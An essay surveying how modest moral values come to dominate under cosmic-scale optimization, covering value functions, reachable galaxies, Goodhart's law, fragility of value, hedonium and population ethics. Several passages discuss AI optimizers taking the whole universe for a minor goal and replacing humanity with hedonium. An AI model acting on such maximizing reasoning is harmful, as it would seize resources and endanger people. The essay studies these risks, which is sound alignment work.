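# Moral values that are harmless at human scale but dominate under extreme optimization

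## What changes when a value is pursued on a cosmic scale

People hold many moral values that rarely require them to give up much. They would rather insects did not suffer, they want wild places to exist, they think some acts are unclean, and they are glad when more people are happy. These values mostly settle small matters, partly because nobody has the means to pursue them very far. Moral philosophers and decision theorists have studied what would happen if an agent had the matter and energy of many galaxies and acted on the same values consistently for a very long time.

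A woman who wishes that insects did not suffer carries wasps out of the kitchen in a glass and stops buying a spray that kills aphids slowly. She usually puts her job, her children and her sleep ahead of this wish without noticing that she is making a choice. An agent with the same wish might decide what happens on the planets of a billion galaxies. Those planets could have forests, and forests like Earth's contain insects. If an insect's life contains more suffering than pleasure, the agent has a reason to oppose every forest within reach. If it contains more pleasure, the agent has a reason to plant forests, or something more densely packed with insects, around every star.

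An optimizer searches many possible outcomes and steers towards those that score highest on some standard. A shopper comparing prices is a weak optimizer. Optimization is extreme when the optimizer has so much power and so many options that the outcome lies far outside anything people have experienced. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, picture such an optimizer as a "cosmic genie" that grants a single wish and can do anything to the accessible cosmos that physics allows, including taking planets apart. The genie cannot do moral reasoning, so it cannot carry out the wish "Do whatever is right", and somebody has to name the standard. They think that advanced AI or nanotechnology might one day have powers close to the genie's.

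### Putting numbers on outcomes

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An axiology alone does not determine what people should do, since someone may consider an outcome better but believe it would be wrong to bring it about, for instance because doing so would mean gambling with other people's lives. A value function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

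Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define the value of a future. It assigns 0 to human extinction and 1 to the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. The value of any other future is the chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, that would be exactly as good as having that other future for certain. If a 30% chance is just as good, the future has a value of 0.3. The method works only for axiologies that rank every pair of gambles and do so consistently. Some moral views hold that certain outcomes cannot be compared, and for them no such number exists.

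At large scales, a great deal depends on how the total good grows with resources. With a linear value, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the good, without limit. With a bounded value, the total can never exceed a fixed amount. A satiable value can be almost fully met with a small share of the available resources, such as a wish that everyone now alive should have enough oxygen. The table gives an invented example of each, with star systems as the unit of resources.

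| Star systems used | Linear: 1 unit per system | Bounded: ceiling of 100, halfway at 1,000 systems | Satiable: 100 units, complete with 1 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 99.9 | 100 |
| 10²² | 10²² | just under 100 | 100 |

For an agent with 10²² star systems, the bounded value in the table is satiable too, but that depends on how high the bound is. If the halfway point were 10³⁰ systems, the value would still be bounded, but doubling the resources would very nearly double the value across the agent's whole reachable range. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a view with a high enough bound is linear for practical purposes.

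### How much there is to use

The affectable universe is the part of the universe that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Ord (2021) calculates its size in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that radius, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill use figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars.

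These figures are upper limits that only something moving at the speed of light could approach. The reachable volume shrinks with the cube of the speed, so ships at a tenth of light speed could get to a thousandth of the matter. Ord adds that 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be unusable. He also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, and recent measurements cast some doubt on that. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a project that maps galaxies to trace the expansion, reports a preference of 3 to 3.5 standard deviations for dark energy that changes over time, once its data are combined with other observations. Physicists usually wait for five standard deviations, though *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), an overview of the evidence, finds it convincing. On Ord's account, if the expansion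 kept accelerating, but more slowly, the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite and the picture roughly the same. More drastic departures from constant density could remove the limit or tear the galaxies apart. The exact number hardly matters for the argument about values, because even a thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 million.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that settling other galaxies is physically possible, based on known physics and what a later civilization could plausibly build. It assumes that people can eventually do on purpose whatever already happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

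Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts on Mercury. Automated factories mine the planet and turn it into mirrors and solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors beam power back to speed up the mining, and after about 31 years Mercury is gone. Fixed launchers then use the collected power to fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from whatever it finds on arrival. They estimate that this machine would weigh 30 grams, and compare it to an acorn, which weighs about one gram and can build a large structure that produces more acorns. The probe brakes with a rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid, makes copies and sends them to the other stars in that galaxy.

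In the most energy-intensive of Armstrong and Sandberg's main scenarios, the launches use six hours of the collectors' output. If the self-copying machine has to weigh 500 tons, the figure rises to about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with a journey of billions of years. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion. The larger number is still below Ord's total, partly because the estimate counts only bright galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg do not forecast that anyone will do this, and they concede that their least conservative assumption is the efficiency of the fission rockets. But if the calculation is even roughly right, a lack of energy would not prevent the launches.

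### Common-sense utopia

Most people would not mention any of this if asked to describe a wonderful future. Their description would be closer to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The whole society fits inside our solar system.

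If value is bounded with a low ceiling, common-sense utopia may score high on the scale from 0 to 1, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.8 as an illustration. If value is linear in resources, it scores only about 10⁻²², because it uses one star out of 10²². On this linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that includes their essay, suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures.

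It is hard to believe that a common-sense utopia could be far from perfect, and this disbelief is some evidence against the claim. A person who feels that such a utopia is close to perfect may have a bounded axiology, in which total value has an upper limit. But she may also never have had occasion to learn what her values imply at a cosmic scale.

### Why ordinary life hides the difference

Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, and that a civilization spanning the affectable universe would control 4×10⁴⁶ watts, more than 10³³ times as much. At the scales people have dealt with so far, a linear value and a bounded value with a distant ceiling lead to the same choices. For example, a charity that can save either one thousand lives or two thousand doesn't need to know which value is correct.

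Diminishing returns also make it harder to see at human scale what people value. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the returns that diminish at familiar scales are mostly those of goods as means to something else. A town's second hospital saves fewer lives than its first, but each life it saves may matter just as much, which is easy to overlook. People's spending at ordinary incomes also reveals little about their moral wants, because nearly all of it goes to private ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, sets out an argument that private wants level off quickly as people get richer, while moral wants level off slowly or not at all. The essay treats this argument with caution, since some selfish wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, may never level off either.

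Economists who ask the public what they would pay to protect part of nature often find that the answers barely change with the amount protected, a pattern called scope insensitivity. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies failed a test of scope sensitivity. In Chung's own experiment, participants watched nine minutes of rainforest footage on a headset or a tablet, then said what they would pay for a programme protecting 20% of the Amazon and for one protecting 50%. They offered more for the larger programme, but not in proportion to its size. Payment rose by about 0.58% for each 1% rise in area, an elasticity of 0.58. If that elasticity holds across the range, people would pay roughly 1.7 times as much to protect two and a half times as much forest.

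Chung takes this as evidence that good pictures work. However, the design favoured that result. Each participant priced both programmes, which made the difference in size hard to overlook, and no group had only a written description. Even so, the response fell well short of proportional.

It is less clear whether that is a mistake. Some of the explanations Chung lists are failures to take in the quantity: people picture a typical patch of forest regardless of the number, or they pay for the satisfaction of having given. Chung also lists diminishing marginal value, which need not be a failure, since a person may really think that the second half of the Amazon matters less than the first. The same doubt applies to common-sense utopia. People may feel that 10²² flourishing star systems would be hardly better than one because they hold a considered view that value has a ceiling, or because they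 can't feel the difference between the two numbers, and we can't tell which from the feeling alone.

### Three ways a value can come to dominate

Linear values can dominate by absorbing nearly all the resources, because an agent that pursues one always has a use for the next galaxy. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's analysis, a linear view counts a future as even half as good as the best only if almost all the reachable resources go to some very specific use. Satiable values compete little for resources because a small amount satisfies them. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI system that could meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. If more resources would serve even one remaining goal, however minor, the system still has a reason to take the rest of the universe.

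A value can also dominate risky choices before anyone has settled a single star. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is linear and a near-best future is worth about 1, common-sense utopia is worth at most about 10⁻²² and the gamble about 10⁻⁵, which makes the gamble at least about 10¹⁷ times better. If someone adds that difference to her other values on the same scale, the other values no longer affect the answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the opposite intuition, that no future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a person can rank the gamble higher and still accept a rule against taking it. It is also disputed whether tiny probabilities should carry this much weight.

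Other values dominate because fulfilling them means preventing people with different values from getting what they want. Someone who believes that the natural processes of the cosmos should run undisturbed wants everyone to leave 20 billion galaxies alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. On a view that values planets full of flourishing lives, such a preserve would give up most of the good that was possible. Baum and Owe trace the case for preservation to the idea that natural processes created everything that exists, including life, and so have value even where nothing lives. They doubt that this outweighs the good of turning dead planets into living ones. For now neither side loses anything from the disagreement, since nobody can reach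 these planets.

The wish about insects could dominate in any of these ways, depending on how its holder defines it. If the wish is for as many contented insects as possible, fulfilling it would use every star. If each bit of insect suffering avoided counts equally, without limit, a tiny chance of sparing a galaxy's worth of insects could outweigh everything else in a decision. If it is a strict rule that no insect may suffer, following it could keep forests off every planet in reach while using almost no resources.

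## How a minor value comes to decide the outcome

### One agent with two values

Suppose an agent cares about two things, human comfort and wild forests, and cares about comfort far more. It has R units of resources. It spends h of them on comfort and n on forests, and it chooses the split that makes this sum as large as possible:

a·ln(1 + h) + b·n, where h + n = R

The natural logarithm, ln, rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so once h is large, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of value. The forest term is linear, so the billionth unit of forest adds as much value as the first. With a = 1000 and b = 10⁻⁶, the agent starts out valuing a unit of comfort about a billion times as much as a unit of forest.

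The best split depends on what one more unit would add. A unit spent on comfort adds a/(1 + h), which shrinks as h grows, while a unit spent on forests always adds b. The agent therefore spends only on comfort until the two amounts are equal, at 1 + h = a/b = 10⁹, and then spends every further unit on forests.

| Total resources, R | Spent on comfort, h | Spent on forests, n | Value from comfort | Value from forests |
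|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 0 | 13,816 | 0 |
| 10⁹ | about 10⁹ | almost 0 | 20,723 | almost 0 |
| 10¹⁰ | about 10⁹ | 9 × 10⁹ | 20,723 | 9,000 |
| 10¹² | about 10⁹ | 9.99 × 10¹¹ | 20,723 | 999,000 |
| 10²² | about 10⁹ | just under 10²² | 20,723 | 10¹⁶ |

This agent's values are the same in every row, but it plants no trees as its resources grow from 10⁶ units to almost 10⁹. An observer who saw only that growth might reasonably conclude that it didn't care about forests. At 10²² units, it spends all but one part in 10¹³ of its resources on them.

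Comfort still gains in absolute terms: the agent spends a thousand times more on it at 10²² units than at 10⁶, and the value from comfort rises by half. But if the agent spent all 10²² units on comfort, the comfort term would reach 50,657, so it gets only about 41% of its maximum. This gap exists because a logarithm never quite levels off, and it would nearly vanish for a truly satiable value.

The result doesn't depend much on the numbers, because even a weak linear preference takes over given enough resources. If the agent cared a million times less about forests, the switch would come at 10¹⁵ units instead of 10⁹, and at 10²² it would still spend all but one part in ten million on them. It would spend nothing on forests at that scale only if b were below 10⁻¹⁹. Replacing the logarithm with a square root, which levels off much more slowly, raises the comfort share at 10²² units to only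 0.0025%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* puts its argument about private and moral wants in the general form f(x) + g(y), where f levels off and g is roughly linear. Economists call a sum of this form quasilinear utility. The linear term need not be moral, and could be a collector's wish for ever more stamps or a wish to build endless temples to a favoured god. A linear demand can also come from a crowd of people whose separate wants all level off. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more once she is, but if a million people want it, their combined demand has no limit.

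### Two linear values and the price of coming second

If the agent also values coral reefs linearly, and a unit spent on reefs adds 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, 1% more than a unit spent on forests, then it spends nothing on forests at any level of wealth. Everything beyond the comfort share goes to reefs, because moving a unit from forests to reefs always adds a little value. Splitting that remainder evenly between the two would reduce the value it yields by only about half a percent, but a strict maximizer will drop forests entirely to avoid that loss.

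The outcome depends on value-efficiency, which is how much value one unit of matter or energy yields on a given view, so small facts can have enormous effects. If reefs turned out to need 2% more energy than the agent had thought, it would switch from filling the universe with reefs to filling it with forests.

How much the losing value matters depends on how widely the efficiencies differ, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that they differ very widely. On a linear view, each parcel of matter adds separately to the total value, at least at large scales. Unless there is an exact tie, one arrangement of matter is then the most efficient, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value-efficiency probably has a fat-tailed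 distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the typical one, as with wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers.

They have less evidence about things valuable in themselves. In one survey they cite, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who each wrote of trading years of life for hours or seconds of ecstasy, but suspect both of exaggerating. A further argument is that even somebody who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should average over the possibilities, and a few extreme possibilities are enough to give the average a fat tail.

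The "moral power laws" hypothesis is bolder, because it concerns only things that people like for their own sake and want to create. According to the hypothesis, a few of these things have more moral value than the rest by many orders of magnitude. For example, one human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for about 430 rat brains. People disagree about which use is better, but it would be a coincidence if the two were nearly equal in value, or if the human brain were the best possible use of that much matter. If the hypothesis is true, people could get almost everything they want from the future and still miss nearly all of the available value.

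Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which appeared five months after Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, is more doubtful. It recommends agnosticism about whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the other likely ones. It also warns against judging which uses are likely from the range of possible uses. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably produces cars because people there are trying to. The essay then offers readers a choice between two ways to spend ten years. They can have ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, or three days of the best experience possible and the remaining time at a level neither good nor bad. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so a person who prefers the first option apparently doesn't believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than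 her own best.

That is weak evidence, because she is judging something she has never felt. The essay points out that natural selection did not shape people for wellbeing. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within a minute but can't gain as much in that time, which may be why agony comes more easily than rapture. A mind with a different history might not have this limit. Nobody has a good estimate of how fat the tail is, though much of this subject depends on it.

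### Why agreement in ordinary cases proves little

The model assumed an agent that knows exactly what it values. People usually learn their values from examples, which leave many cases undecided. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three theories of wellbeing. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. According to preference-satisfactionism, it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, which count whether or not anybody enjoys them. All three support much the same help for a poor family today, because money, schooling and medicine serve all of these ends. They differ on how good a future full of "happiness machines" would be, meaning beings in permanent bliss with no autonomy and no growth. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that theories of wellbeing extend the same everyday intuitions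 in different directions, much as many curves can pass through the same few points and then diverge.

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) starts with a milder case. Grip strength and arm strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. National happiness follows the same pattern. Scandinavian countries come top when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" by hearing it applied to a millionaire with a loving family and denied to a prisoner in chronic pain. The two cases differ on every measure, so she can't learn from them which measure the word refers to. Two people might therefore agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness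 and never discover that they mean slightly different things by it.

He then applies this to morality. Under nearly every moral system, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, partly because people find a system plausible when it fits such ordinary cases. In his deliberately absurd extrapolations, a utilitarian with unlimited power fills the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer has everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

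At this point Alexander admits that his scatter-plot metaphor has failed, because the ideal outcome under one morality can be terrible under another. If two measures follow bell curves in a population of a million and have a correlation of 0.9, the top scorer on one will stand about 4.9 standard deviations above average on it and can expect to stand about 4.4 above average on the other, a level that only about six people in the million exceed. She does very well on both, whereas the religious believer sees a universe of drugged nervous tissue as an abomination. Alexander replaces the scatter plot with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, where several lines share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. He says his own morality amounts to following all the lines at once, which is easy while they share track but becomes impossible once they split.

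### Noise and breakdown

The two pictures match a distinction in the study of Goodhart's law. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways the relationship between a goal and its proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal, can collapse.

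In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a very high proxy also selects for lucky noise, so the goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests, though still higher than it would have without selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The coach would get some tall players with little skill, but he could allow for that in advance by expecting less of them.

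Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The fitted formula may be too simple, leaving out terms that were tiny in every observed case but grow large in more extreme ones. Or the underlying process may change, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate.

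Pleasure shows how this might work for a moral value. In ordinary lives, pleasure tends to come with friendship, good food, rest and work that goes well, so it is a fair guide to how a life is going. An optimizer that can produce pleasure directly doesn't need any of these things. Its options fall outside the conditions in which pleasure was a fair guide, and adjusting for noise won't correct that.

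How much harm comes from strongly optimizing an imperfect proxy depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. The harm is slight if the error follows a bell curve, but if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a better proxy score goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring options.

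El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among the top options, yet the goal itself keeps rising without limit. They call this the benign case. If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, the goal rises by about 0.8 points for each extra point of proxy.

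They also construct a case where optimizing the proxy drives the average value of the goal toward zero. The error has a fat tail, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so an extreme proxy score is almost always due to an extreme error. For one choice of their parameters, the goal averages 1 before selection, about 0.0001 when the proxy score must exceed 100, and about 0.000001 when it must exceed 1,000. At such high scores, raising the required score tenfold divides the goal's average by about 100.

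Alexander's religious believer and utilitarian are closer to this second case, since what scores highest for one is terrible for the other. But Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the link between error and goal to show what can happen. Nobody has measured how errors about value are distributed across the things an advanced civilization could build, so we can't tell from the mathematics which case applies.

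### One missing factor

So far the values have been terms in a sum, so a high score on one could make up for a low score on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave more like a product. A world of happy and free people who were all copies of one another might be worth little, because its near-zero score for diversity would multiply all its other scores. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except that they are severely depressed. That person's wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

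In one toy model, a future's score is the product of N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the expected score is 2⁻ᴺ, which halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected score is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. One low factor can cause most of the loss. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

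The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get freedom right might also get diversity right. If all five factors always moved together, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times the figure for independent factors. If they were independent but never fell below 0.5, it would be 0.24. The model also treats futures as random draws, which suits Moorhouse and MacAskill's question of how good the future would be if nobody made a serious effort to steer it towards the best outcomes. An optimizer that knew every factor would not neglect any of them, so the danger lies in a factor that nobody has thought to include. If value were h times n in the earlier model, for example, the agent would spend half its resources on each at every scale.

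*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell with formalizing the worry that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic if the system uses resources as fully as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the idea in its best-known form in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals.

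Yudkowsky gives three examples of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one. A mind without boredom might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, would give itself only the feelings. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. He grants that losing some values would do less damage, and he isn't sure the third mind is possible. He disagrees that any successful mind would get bored, arguing that an efficient optimizer explores only as long as exploring is useful, then repeats the best thing it has found.

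In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument for Yudkowsky's claim, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart. Two standards may agree on the small set of options that people have tried but disagree on the vastly larger set that extreme optimization searches. If the agreement fails completely, the option that scores highest on the slightly wrong standard is no better by the right standard than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing. Carlsmith doesn't find this airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement fails. He also reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples, each of which removes a whole dimension of value, are rather specific ways of being slightly different.

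Suppose that the designers of the agent in the forest model meant to give comfort a weight of 1000 but set it to 1. The agent then devotes about 10⁶ of its 10²² units to comfort instead of 10⁹. By the designers' own standard, comfort yields 13,816 instead of 20,723, about a third less. If they leave comfort out, the agent devotes nothing to it, although full provision would have taken only one part in 10¹³ of its resources. With linear values, even a tiny error in the weights can decide the outcome. For example, an agent that overrates forests by 2% builds no reefs. In this model, fragility therefore depends on the shape of the value and the type of mistake.

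### Are people's values fragile towards each other?

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument from extremal Goodhart, as he states it, sets no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be to be ruinous. Yudkowsky applies the argument to artificial minds, whose values might be alien, but if small errors in values are ruinous, then small differences between people's values should be too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a universe of blissful repetition, or of perfect experiences inside a machine, which are among Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have almost everything in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss everywhere and negative utilitarians for an empty universe.

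Carlsmith extends the reasoning to a conclusion he rejects, that a person could trust the universe only to herself as she is at this moment. Her values shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so she has reason to distrust even her future self. Carlsmith thinks that many people, given power over the universe, would produce something far better than a worthless one, and that the premises can be relaxed at many points. He also thinks that much of the horror comes from imagining any single agent with total power, whatever its values.

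A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if adding agents with different values makes things worse for those already here, then ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone alive, which seems false. The objection works against a blanket fear of other people's values, but it has less force against extreme optimization, because a newborn among eight billion people doesn't have the power to rearrange galaxies.

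A more hopeful reply is that people would converge if they reflected for long enough with good information. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He cites Yudkowsky's own reason for doubt, which is that failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs but nothing comparable corrects values. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that even if moral truth existed, it would not guarantee convergence, because a ruler could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid arguments that might change his mind.

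In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a personal essay written with the AI model Claude, Stafiniak (2026) argues that the fragility claim fails whether or not people's values converge. If they do, starting points as different as Aztec child sacrifice and Scandinavian social democracy lead to the same region, so value must be robust. If they don't, "human values" does not refer to a single target, so there is nothing definite for an optimizer to miss.

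Neither half of this argument is quite enough. All the starting points on Stafiniak's list belong to humans, who share human bodies, childhoods and a capacity for boredom. If they converged, that would suggest that cultural differences can disappear, but it would tell us little about a mind that lacks one of those shared features. And even if humanity has no common values, each person still has her own, and an outcome can satisfy none of them. Stafiniak accepts this and fairly describes it as a political conflict between value systems, but the losing side may still lose nearly everything.

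How much people have to fear from each other's values depends on which values they disagree about. Someone who wants something satiable, such as a safe home for everyone now alive, only needs whoever is in charge to give it some weight. When values are linear, having similar values may not help. Two classical utilitarians might have agreed about every practical question in their lives and differ only over which of two almost identical states of mind is the best pleasure. If each would rate the other's favourite at 99% of her own, either could hand the universe to the other and lose only 1% of what she values. But if value-efficiency falls off as steeply as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, she might lose almost all of it.

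## Adding up happiness and suffering

### A sum with no ceiling

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, meaning how well each life goes for the being who lives it:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here n is the number of beings, and each w is the lifetime welfare of one of them, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than no life at all. Philosophers call such an axiology additive because the value of a world is the sum of separate contributions from each being in it. Knutsson (2019) gives the matching rule for action in *The world destruction argument*: an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater sum.

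Maximising total welfare is mild advice for a charity. A clinic might have to choose between giving fifty people two more healthy years each and giving five people ten more each. The first option adds 100 years and the second adds 50, so the theory favours the first, as would many donors who have never heard of it. The clinic can raise the welfare of a few individuals, but it has almost no influence over how many individuals exist and none over what kinds of beings exist. An agent with the resources of many galaxies controls all three. Because total welfare has no upper limit, the agent has a reason to turn every star and planet into whatever yields the most welfare.

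Delay then means losing a vast number of possible lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars, and estimates that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could run some 10³⁸ human minds at once. On this estimate, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom substitutes ten billion biological humans per star. The loss still exceeds 10¹³ lives per second, which is more lives per millisecond than there are people alive today.

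Bostrom concludes that preventing extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the total possible value, while extinction would lose all of it. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

That assumes a civilization that survives will last a very long time. *High risk, low reward* models each century as having the same value v and the same extinction risk r, which gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, and with a risk of 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. The expected value becomes astronomical only if the risk becomes very low and stays there.

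### From stars to hedonium

If welfare consists of pleasure, the agent needs to find the most efficient way to produce it. Hedonium is matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible from the available resources. EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman.

Bostrom describes the first steps in a passage quoted by Stafforini. The agent turns matter into computronium, which is arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to run euphoric digital minds. It can then simplify the minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. An efficient designer would leave out eyesight and, by the same reasoning, language, memory and plans unless they increased the pleasure. The agent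 would then make as many copies of the result as the available energy allowed.

In this plan, the welfare of people now alive counts as much as anyone else's. But their bodies, planet and sunlight could support hedonium instead, and if hedonium yields more pleasure per unit of energy, replacing them would increase the total. Baum and Owe call this the Difficult Question: if people could replace humanity with something superior in all morally relevant respects, and all humans would die, should they do it? One can't object that the replacements would lack art or love, because if those matter morally, the replacements would be superior in them too.

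Baum and Owe think it is wrong to favour a species merely because it is one's own, which seems to support replacement. They also report the intuition that it is unfair to ask people to bring about their own and their families' deaths. The further question of whether to replace all life on Earth troubles even people who give humans no special status. Baum and Owe favour sparing Earth and its surroundings, but admit they cannot definitively refute the case for replacing everything.

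Bostrom suggests a larger reserve in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2014). Humans and other animals would keep the Milky Way, while a hundred billion other galaxies would become hedonium. Bostrom leans towards this option and considers it consistent with giving morality great weight, but Haggstrom questions whether it is. Although the reserve is a tiny fraction of the whole, a total utilitarian would care about how many lives it could support. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of part of the book, gives Bostrom's estimate that the reachable resources could support 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. One galaxy in a hundred billion could then support about 10⁴⁷, and a strict maximizer would leave it to humans only if they produced as much happiness with it as hedonium would.

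AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarian influence in AI companies, argues that utilitarians who couldn't secure both human survival and a near-maximal sum would probably not put survival first. It cites one estimate, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Many utilitarians would reject the conclusion about survival, but maximizing the sum does favor it when no compromise is available.

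### One enormous life or very many small ones

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so maximizing total happiness requires that they all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". If the monster always gains even slightly more from a meal than a starving person would, and never becomes full, it receives everything.

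Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life. But he thought the number of lives could have the same effect, since a population can be any size. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 10¹². A population of 10¹⁵ people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 0.01 each, has a total of 10¹³, so total utilitarianism ranks it higher.

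Parfit also showed that this conclusion is hard to avoid even for people who don't start by adding up welfare. Adding another ten billion people elsewhere at 50 to the ten billion at 100 doesn't seem to make the world worse, because the newcomers have good lives and nobody loses anything. Bringing everyone to 80 then seems to be an improvement, because it raises the total from 1,500 billion to 1,600 billion and removes the inequality. Twenty billion people at 80 therefore seem better than the original ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Anyone who denies that this outcome is better than the original has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

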